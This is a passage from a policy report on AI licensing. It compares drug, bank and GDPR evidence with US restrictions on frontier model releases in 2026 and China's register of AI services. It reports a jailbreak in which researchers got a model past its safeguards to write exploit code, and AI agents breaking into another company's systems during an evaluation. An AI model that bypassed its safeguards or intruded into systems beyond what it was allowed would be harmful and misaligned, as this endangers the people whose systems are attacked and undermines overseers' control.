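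These estimates are shaky. They separate eight influences using only 64 yearly observations, and technology spending grew so steadily that its estimated effect could reflect other long-term changes. The Federal Register covers the whole economy, so its length is a poor measure of banking rules in particular. Jones and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for the gain from easing both regulation and capital requirements, with 13 banks a year in one place and five or six in another. Either would be small compared with the average of 185 new banks a year between 1960 and 2006.

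They also warn that lower capital requirements could mean more failures among young banks. A count of new banks does not measure this safety effect of licensing. Both teams worked for the Federal Reserve System, which supervises banks, but their results are quite compatible with regulation having done harm.

### Data protection: costs without a licence

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. Among other things, it required app developers to ask users' permission before using their data for targeted advertising, and to let them see, correct and erase it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The paper's model of the market implies that in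 the long run, the GDPR reduced app use and the total benefit to consumers by about a third.

These estimates are very large for a rule that required no permission, and they are probably too high. Apps leave a store for many reasons, and without a comparison group of similar apps that the GDPR didn't affect, it is hard to tell which departures it caused. Many apps also have hardly any users, so if a third of apps disappeared, consumers could lose much less than a third of the value they get from apps. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody knows which of the missing apps would have become popular.

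The benefit to privacy is also uncertain. *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes European apps as less intrusive after the law. But *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a comparison of apps in the UK Play Store, found no large change in how third-party trackers were distributed among them. The evidence of a benefit is better for websites. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that sites used fewer trackers after the GDPR, including sites meant for people outside the EU.

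*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a study by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg of the outside technology suppliers, or vendors, that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. The study found that websites used fewer vendors after the GDPR took effect, but that concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

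Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, so a 17% rise doesn't mean that the leaders gained 17 percentage points of the market. For example, if three companies' shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 60%, 25% and 15%, concentration rises by about 17%. Johnson and his co-authors also found that the overall increase had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising vendors.

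The GDPR also created a market for newcomers, because websites needed software to ask visitors for consent. According to *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024), fewer than 20 suppliers of this software were active before the GDPR, and websites adopted 30 new ones in 2020 alone. The early leader, Iubenda, had served more than 40% of the websites that used such software, but competitors such as Cookiebot and OneTrust quickly took much of its share. AI licensing could similarly create work for new testing and auditing firms, though this would do little to help small developers that had to pay them.

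### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI models have much shorter commercial lives than medicines. A drug company can accept an 11-month review because a patent may protect its product for years afterwards, but an AI developer's lead may last only weeks.

The familiarity advantage might matter less in AI licensing, however. In the FDA data, about six more previous submissions saved a firm three months, when the average successful review took about 25 months. The same proportion of a 30-day AI review would be less than four days. A familiar developer could gain much more if the AI regulator had no deadline. The developer would also build up a record quickly, because it might submit several models a year.

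The cost of a licence relative to the rest of the business matters at least as much. Many apps are cheap to make and earn very little, so even a modest compliance cost can close them. The GDPR evidence is therefore most relevant to a broad licence such as New York's A3356, and a poor guide to a rule for developers who spend $100 million on a training run.

Banking looks closer to frontier AI in this respect. The median US state charges $3,000 to apply for a bank charter but requires $1.5 million in capital, and a bank in New York City may need over $30 million. Raising the money is the main obstacle, as it is for anyone who wants to train a frontier model. However, a bank keeps its capital after it opens, whereas a developer can't recover what it spends on safety tests. The effects of AI licensing may also be hard to measure. If training costs rose in the year that a licence took effect,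 economists might be unable to separate the effects of the two, just as Adams and Gramlich could not separate the effects of regulation from those of the financial crisis.

Approval rules can also bind foreign suppliers. Foreign drug companies have to satisfy the FDA before they can sell in the United States, and they did slightly better there than American ones. Many multinational companies apply the GDPR's protections worldwide because that is simpler than running two systems. An AI licence could similarly bind a foreign company that wanted American business customers. It would have much less reach over one that published a model for anyone to download, because copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas a generic drug maker needs a factory and its own approval.

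Most AI evaluations also take far less time than clinical trials for drugs, which can last a decade. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting present a theory of how the length of testing affects a regulator's mistakes. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms, and the good products it wrongly rejects come mainly from small ones. When testing is long, the pattern reverses. If the theory applies to AI, a regulator should be especially careful about approving models from a developer it already knows.

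## How the US government came to approve model releases in 2026

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models after a government order and waited for officials to let it restore them. That same month, OpenAI limited the launch of another model at the government's request. Officials relied on an export-control letter and private requests. They later wrote a framework for such cases but did not publish it.

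### Mythos and the June executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. The Information reported that Anthropic shared it with selected partners instead of putting it on general sale. About 50 organisations used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. The government had no rules yet on who should have a model, but when Anthropic wanted to add another 70 organisations, the White House objected, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

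The government's security argument is that defenders should get a head start. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, so hospitals, banks and software makers are safer if they get it some weeks before criminals do. But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and everyone else has to wait for access.

In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. This was a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

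President Trump was due to sign a broad executive order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". The change reportedly followed calls from his former AI adviser, David Sacks, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). A mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary one of up to 30 days, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026). If these accounts are right, industry leaders used their influence to weaken the review, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they wanted it as a barrier to newcomers.

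Trump signed the narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may, but does not have to, ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it early.

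When a rule depends on a classified test of the finished model rather than a compute threshold, developers can't know in advance whether it will apply, so they have to ask.

Under the order, the government has access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can then have the model before the public does. If they had it for two weeks, the public could wait up to 44 days in total. Epoch AI found that the median leading model stayed in the lead for only about 49 days.

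To reassure developers, the order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this clause covers only that section, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Another provision preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, so the government could still block a model under one of those laws, and it did so ten days later.

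### How an export rule removed Fable 5 from the domestic market

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

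At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Americans could lawfully keep using the models. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so any reply to a user might have violated the directive. That evening it began switching off both models for everyone.

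Officials may have intended to block Fable 5 for Americans as well as foreigners. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they did, and that they knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences. A general shutdown fits that aim better than a ban on foreigners. But this account comes from one official, and the directive covered only foreign nationals.

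The legal authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters can normally check published regulations to see which goods need a licence. The Commerce Department can also write privately to a company to say that it needs a licence for something specific. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. After Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June, an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog confirmed that it was an "is informed" letter.

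Commerce's idea of an export was much less familiar. Tech Policy Press points out that export rules have long covered software, source code and non-public technical data sent electronically. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only the model's answers, not Anthropic's code or weights. According to the Harvard essay, it is unsettled whether sending such an answer to a foreigner counts as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export law as unprecedented. If an answer is an export, the department could demand a licence for almost any American AI service that foreigners use, without a new statute. If it isn't, the directive may have had no sound legal basis. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but complied, and Commerce lifted it 18 days later with the question still open.

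Few people took part in the decision. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter from members of Congress to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, described the measure as a licence requirement on the public distribution of a model and a significant new use of export powers.

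### Was Fable 5 dangerous?

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) for Fable 5. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. If these results are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, because they could have used a model the directive didn't cover.

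Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The tests also don't remove the government's reason for caution. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's abilities. An official who learned that someone had bypassed them, even for a trivial task, could reasonably have wanted to know what else the method could do. It is harder to justify giving Anthropic no written details of the concern, since the company was best placed to check it.

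Anthropic thought the standard was unworkable as a general rule because no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak. Recalling models for having one would halt almost all releases. But Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with clear and fair procedures, which is a form of licensing or something close to it.

### The staged return

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 approved American institutions. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* relays a report that these included major corporations and government agencies. The letter lifted the licence requirement for the listed institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press. It did not mention Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The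 more dangerous version came back first because its users were few and known to officials.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made the product slightly worse for customers. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and significant computing power for government research. It also planned a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

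Anthropic has the resources to do this, but smaller companies might struggle if officials came to expect the same from every developer. So far these are one company's commitments, and Anthropic described the common standard it wanted as voluntary.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's choice of customers

OpenAI had planned a public launch of GPT-5.6 for late June, but the White House's cybersecurity and science-policy offices asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

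The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. It covered all three versions of the model, including Luna, the cheapest and fastest, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. This differs from medicines regulation, in which the regulator decides whether a company may sell a drug but doesn't choose which hospitals receive it first.

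Altman told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders who needed them. The point about defenders is awkward for the government, since companies outside the approved 20 may also have software that needs protecting. OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest way to a general release.

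The administration cleared OpenAI's model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to a report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

### Who gained and who lost

| Model | Restriction | Who had access in the meantime | Wait for general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | No customers | 19 days, after three days on sale |
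| Mythos 5 | From 12 June | About 100 US institutions from 26 June | Not intended for general release |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | Around 20 companies | 13 days |

Anthropic had no sales of Fable 5, its newest public model, for 19 days, more than a third of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top. It kept selling its older models, so it lost only part of its business. A start-up whose only product was Fable 5 would have had nothing to sell.

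Anthropic's competitors probably gained customers in June. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that businesses had to scramble for alternatives. The nearest was GPT-5.5 Pro, which had almost the same score as Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index that month. Some customers must have switched, at least for a few days, but nobody has published figures showing how many did, or how many stayed with OpenAI or Google after Fable 5 returned.

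Any advantage to OpenAI was brief, because its own new model was restricted two weeks later. For eight days in July, customers could buy Fable 5 but not GPT-5.6. OpenAI still lost less, because it had warning, could prepare customers for a limited launch, and never had to withdraw a product people were using.

The arrangement intentionally gave the approved partners early access. A security company among the 20 could plausibly have offered its clients work that a rival outside the group could not match for 13 days. Nobody has measured this advantage, and 13 days is short for a business whose contracts last years. Foreign customers waited longer for Mythos 5, because the first clearance covered only American institutions and Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the government at the end of June.

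Amazon's researchers wrote the report that led to the directive, but its cloud service also sold Fable 5 and lost access to it along with everyone else. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's Bedrock platform was later one of the routes to the GPT-5.6 preview. Although none of this shows that Amazon reported the flaw to help its business, it illustrates why a regulator should independently check a company's claims about another developer's model before acting on them.

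### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and on 3 August the White House announced that they had met the deadline. It did not plan to publish the framework. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it was unclear who could become a trusted partner or whether foreign governments would qualify.

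Reports differ on how many smaller developers have seen the framework. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended a briefing on 4 August, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The Next Web, citing Semafor, reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source AI companies. Both reports could be true if the smaller companies at the briefing were a few exceptions or did not build AI models. Either way, developers that were not invited couldn't simply read the framework, because the White House had not made it public.

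A secret review framework affects competition because developers that know what a review involves can prepare for it during training, while others have to guess and may have to redo work. Drug companies with more previous submissions waited less for FDA approval, but newcomers could at least read the FDA's requirements. Under a secret framework, companies familiar with the process would have an advantage in both experience and knowledge of the requirements.

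More than 25 organisations made a similar argument in a letter to the White House in September, including the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning consumer group Public Citizen. Another group, Protect Democracy, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to make the government disclose the framework and the legal authority behind it.

As The Next Web acknowledges, revealing exactly which abilities the government tests would also show attackers which ones it doesn't. That is a reason to keep the test questions secret, but the order requires only the benchmarking process to be classified. Officials could still publish the timetable, how they choose partners and how to challenge a decision without helping attackers.

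Secret criteria also make favouritism easier. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model and refusing the other, or approving a developer his family has invested in while holding back its competitor. Conner does not claim that either has happened, and he accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He objects that outsiders could not tell a sound decision from a corrupt one.

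The treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI is the only real comparison available, and it offers evidence both for and against official hostility towards Anthropic. The government had been in conflict with Anthropic since February, when the Pentagon moved to designate it a supply-chain risk, and it used compulsion against Anthropic but only a request with OpenAI. But Anthropic had already released its model and had reportedly refused to pause, whereas OpenAI had been showing officials its model for weeks. Those differences could explain the harsher treatment without any hostility. The restriction on OpenAI also counts against the idea that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic. Published criteria would allow outsiders to check whether each company had met the same standard.

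### From GPT-6 Astra to the White House Accord

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month. Both came after officials had finished the framework, but its secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell what it required of either company. A limited first release doesn't show whether officials asked for the limits, because Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview in April, while OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request.

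Events in the months between had strengthened the case for some oversight. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed three break-ins by its own models. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation at the time, so a check at release would have come too late, although The Next Web presents the attack as exactly what a review before release should address. The attack fits better with Gregory Smith's argument for regulating development as well as release.

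On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. They are to maintain internal controls, an internal safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no enforceable requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

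The Accord does not require government consent for any release. Its effect on smaller developers, if any, is likely to be indirect. Six very large companies have agreed on a standard of responsible conduct that includes an outside auditor and a board committee. If officials later used that standard to decide which developers to trust, a company with 15 employees would have to meet requirements suited to companies with thousands.

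By the autumn, the federal centre that tests models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that, according to two former officials, the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that politics would influence the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money. If every frontier release had to go through a body this small, delays could grow, much as FDA reviews were slower when the agency had fewer reviewers.

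The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and appears to have stayed unpublished into December. On 4 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, promised that within a week or two a government task force would list all the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers. Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* does not report him mentioning the framework, which might not be on such a list because it is voluntary.

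Congress may eventually replace these arrangements. Democrats won both houses in November, and Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her version would expand safety incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A developer could meet these reporting and audit requirements without waiting for permission.

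### Does "de facto licensing" fit?

Conner and others call the American arrangement *de facto licensing*, and the GPT-5.6 release fits the term well. OpenAI wanted an open launch and no statute required it to have a licence, but it waited 13 days until the administration agreed. Officials also decided which customers could have the model during the wait.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. How voluntary it was depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request to pause, and had then lost both models, so OpenAI had reason to expect consequences even if nobody threatened it. But OpenAI had been working with officials since before the order in Anthropic's case, and might have agreed to a short preview anyway.

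The term "de facto" is too weak for the licensing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce letter made it unlawful to provide the models to foreign nationals without a licence. That is licensing in the full sense, though it covered only two models from one company and came after their release. Only American customers' loss of access was de facto, since they could legally have kept using both models.

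Other releases were less like licensing. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, but unless Google also waited for consent, this was closer to registration.

It is less certain that the US has a licensing system than that it made licensing decisions. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from the request to OpenAI that Anthropic was not a special case. Two companies in one month is a good reason to suspect a general practice, especially since a source close to the second case said that models of that calibre were now treated this way. But two cases are still few, and both came before the framework existed. The best test would be a developer releasing a covered model against officials' wishes. If the government did nothing, the framework would be as voluntary as promised in the June order. If it sent another export-control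 letter, developers would have little reason to treat the next request as optional.

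## How China's register of generative AI services works

China publishes its approval procedure and a list of approved services, whereas the United States kept its own procedure and list from outsiders in 2026. A company that wants to offer the Chinese public a chatbot or an image generator usually has to go through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. According to the CAC's notice for September and October, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), its register contained 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 applications under a lighter procedure.

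The register's legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government departments issued jointly. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023.

### Which services need an entry

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model and keeps it in-house is exempt. Public services must undergo assessment and filing only if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures don't define. A general chatbot presumably qualifies, since millions of people could ask it about politics, but it is less clear whether a photo-editing tool does.

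China's rule applies to models based on their audience, whereas Anderljung and colleagues wanted to select them by their likely capability. The rule has no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies, and even an individual can count as a provider. A student's political chatbot may therefore need an entry in the register even though a frontier model that is never released outside the laboratory does not.

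### From the safety tests to the published list

A provider covered by the rule has to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's overview of Chinese AI regulation, traces the filing requirement to earlier rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic media (2023). The 2023 rules also cover companies that supply the technology behind someone else's product, so two firms may have to file for the same service.

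For the assessment, providers use *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets requirements for training data, the model and the safety measures around it. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source, the main figures are 31 categories of risk, at least 2,000 test questions, at least 10,000 keywords and a 5% limit on unacceptable material in training data.

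The questions test what the model writes and also when it declines to answer. The standard's forerunner, in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, had a separate question bank for each. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese policy documents.)

The standard is formally a recommendation. But according to its introduction, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), it supports filing, registration and testing. A provider that ignored it would be asking officials for an entry in the register while declining to meet the standard they use.

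A provider applies through its local CAC office, and the national CAC completes the filing. The service is then added to the published list with a filing number. The provider must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page, so customers can check whether the service is approved.

In this report's terms, the register works as licensing, though on paper it looks like the mild form of registration. The Interim Measures give no grounds for refusing an entry, set no deadline for a decision and don't say that filing must come before launch. But in practice companies treat an entry as permission. Apple kept its AI features out of China until it had one, and news reports described the entry as regulatory approval.

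The penalties are milder than those in New York's A3356, which included a felony. The Measures contain no fines of their own, and officials must first apply China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. For services offered from abroad, the CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which in China generally means blocking.

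### The lighter route for applications

A company can avoid the national filing if its application directly calls another developer's model that is already on the register, whether through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or by other means. The company registers with the local CAC office instead.

This helps small firms that would never have trained a model, but it also gives other small firms a reason not to train one. Suppose a full filing costs a start-up 2 million yuan in tests and staff time, and a local registration costs 200,000 yuan (both figures are invented). A start-up that uses an approved developer's model saves 1.8 million yuan, before counting the cost of training. If only one approved model suited its product, that model's owner could raise its charges by nearly 1.8 million yuan before filing its own model became the better option for the start-up. But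 there are hundreds of approved services, so the start-up can usually go elsewhere and probably keeps most of the saving.

The start-up still depends on its supplier. If the supplier closed or lost its entry in the register, the start-up would have to find another approved model. Every product built on the model must also display its name, which gives the supplier free advertising.

Local registrations have grown faster than national filings. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the increase during that year, which together give the 2024 totals. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives the totals for August 2026.

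| Date | Services with a national filing | Applications with a local registration |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first ten months of 2026, filings rose by 66% and registrations by 120%. Registrations may have grown faster because the two routes steer firms towards approved models. But they would probably grow faster in any country where AI applications were spreading, because far more companies want to use a model than to build one.

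### Publishing a model and running a service

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers publish the weights of their models. The Interim Measures don't mention open weights, but they regulate services, and weights generate nothing until someone runs them. A developer that only publishes weights therefore seems to fall outside the filing requirement. If it also runs a public chatbot or sells access through an API, it is a provider and the requirement applies.

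Someone who downloads a model's weights and uses them to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public also becomes a provider, but it is less clear whether that person needs a full filing or only local registration. Running an unmodified copy of a model on the register might count as calling an approved model "by other means", which requires only local registration. A retrained model may no longer be the one the CAC approved, so a full filing looks more likely. The Measures also require providers to use foundation models from lawful sources, but do not specify whether a foreign model that anyone can download qualifies.

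A Chinese developer can therefore make a model available worldwide by publishing it, even without permission to run a chatbot in China. An unlicensed developer of a closed model has no equivalent option in China, because selling the public access to a model requires an entry in the register.

### Apple's two-year wait

Apple released its AI features, Apple Intelligence, in the United States in autumn 2024. There, it supplements its own technology with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which is not available in China. CNA's *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* reports that the big American developers bar Chinese users or limit their access, and that Chinese regulators would probably not approve the developers' services anyway. Even without the register, Apple might therefore have had no American model to offer in China.

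Apple turned to Alibaba, whose Qwen models were already on the register. The Interim Measures require foreign companies to comply with China's foreign investment laws, but don't oblige them to find a Chinese partner. Apple sought one because it wanted a more powerful model than its own basic tools, and the models available to it in China were Chinese.

Apple's Shanghai subsidiary also obtained an entry for the company's own service, Apple Intelligence, on 8 July 2026, according to ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). Official records for the iPhone 15 Pro and later iPhones now list three filing numbers, one for Apple's service and two for Alibaba's models. Apple's number appears to contain the date 16 June 2025. If Apple applied on that date, the review took almost 13 months, whereas Fable 5 was off the American market for 19 days. But the date may record some other step.

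Alibaba may have done more than supply Qwen. Reuters' *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, which relies on three unnamed people, reported in August that Alibaba had also helped Apple train a model specially for China. Reuters thought this would make Apple the first foreign company with approval to offer its own model there. Whether it was first depends on whose model Samsung uses, because the notice that announced Apple's entry also listed Samsung's Galaxy AI, as Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* shows. The two entries show that foreign companies can get on the register.

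Apple began a trial for Chinese developers on 4 November with 18 features, and scheduled the public release for December. Apple's July filing covered only phones. A headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) shows that the filing expanded to tablets and laptops on 9 November. Qazinform's *Alibaba’s Qwen AI to be integrated into Apple Intelligence in major partnership* reports that users will choose whether to turn Qwen on, and that Alibaba has promised not to train its models on their requests.

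The analyst Zhang Yi told AFP that Apple's delay came from "compliance costs" rather than slow research, and that working with local partners meant giving up some control over prices and the product. Chinese phone makers such as Huawei had two years to sell AI features that Apple couldn't match. Alibaba got onto Apple's devices, and its American-listed shares rose about 4% in early trading on news of the July entry. The harm to Apple is harder to see in its accounts, because its revenue in Greater China had grown by 21% in the latest quarter, though it might have grown faster with the AI features.

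### Has the register protected large Chinese developers?

The register does not appear to have closed the market to newcomers. The number of filed services has quadrupled since the end of 2024, and new companies have joined the list. In September 2026, the start-up StepFun obtained an entry for a phone service alongside the established manufacturers Honor and Xiaomi, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026).

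DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are better evidence than the totals, and they show that the register didn't keep out well-funded newcomers. Both companies date from 2023, the year the Interim Measures took effect, so they developed under the register. By 2026 an official Chinese report was naming them as developers of open models with a trillion parameters, according to UDN's *從「嘗鮮」漸變日常幫手 陸生成式AI用戶突破7億人* (2026). Unlike typical small firms, both could pay for tests and lawyers, because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba.

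ABC Color warns that the totals do not equal the number of models or the number of companies, and Alibaba alone accounts for at least two entries. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* counts 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months. That figure may overstate competition, because it counts business registrations and most such firms will probably never train a model.

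The CAC's notices count only completed filings. The most useful addition would be the number of applicants that it turned away or that gave up. As with American medicines, counting them might reveal a much larger advantage for big firms.

There is little evidence on prices. In a passing remark, a CSET translator refers to "cutthroat competition" in the Chinese industry and doubts for that reason that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, but gives no price data. If the translator is right, this counts against the idea that approved developers share a comfortable monopoly. It doesn't show that an unlicensed developer could have joined them, since a thousand approved services can undercut each other while other developers wait for approval.

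The register therefore does not appear to have frozen the Chinese market in favour of its incumbents. It is plausible, but untested, that it costs small model developers proportionately more and nudges them into building on larger firms' models. The clearest advantage so far is the one Chinese developers have over foreign ones, and American companies' own restrictions on Chinese users explain part of it.

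### Content control, safety and industrial policy

The standard's title includes the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Chinese officials also use the register for purposes that some Western supporters of licensing would not consider safety.

Content control is the most prominent part of the rules. The Interim Measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. CSET (2024) judged that a draft of the current standard dealt with some cybersecurity problems but focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Earlier documents in the series included guidance on questions about China's political system and history. The final version of the current standard added much more on personal information and copyright.

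Some of the rules, such as those against discrimination, promoting terrorism and misusing personal data, would count as safety rules in any country. But the register is poorly suited to addressing the dangers that worried American officials in 2026. It applies when a service is offered to the public, and a model's ability to break into computers doesn't by itself require the developer to file. A Chinese developer could run an internal evaluation like the one behind the Hugging Face attack without registering, although other laws would forbid the attack itself.

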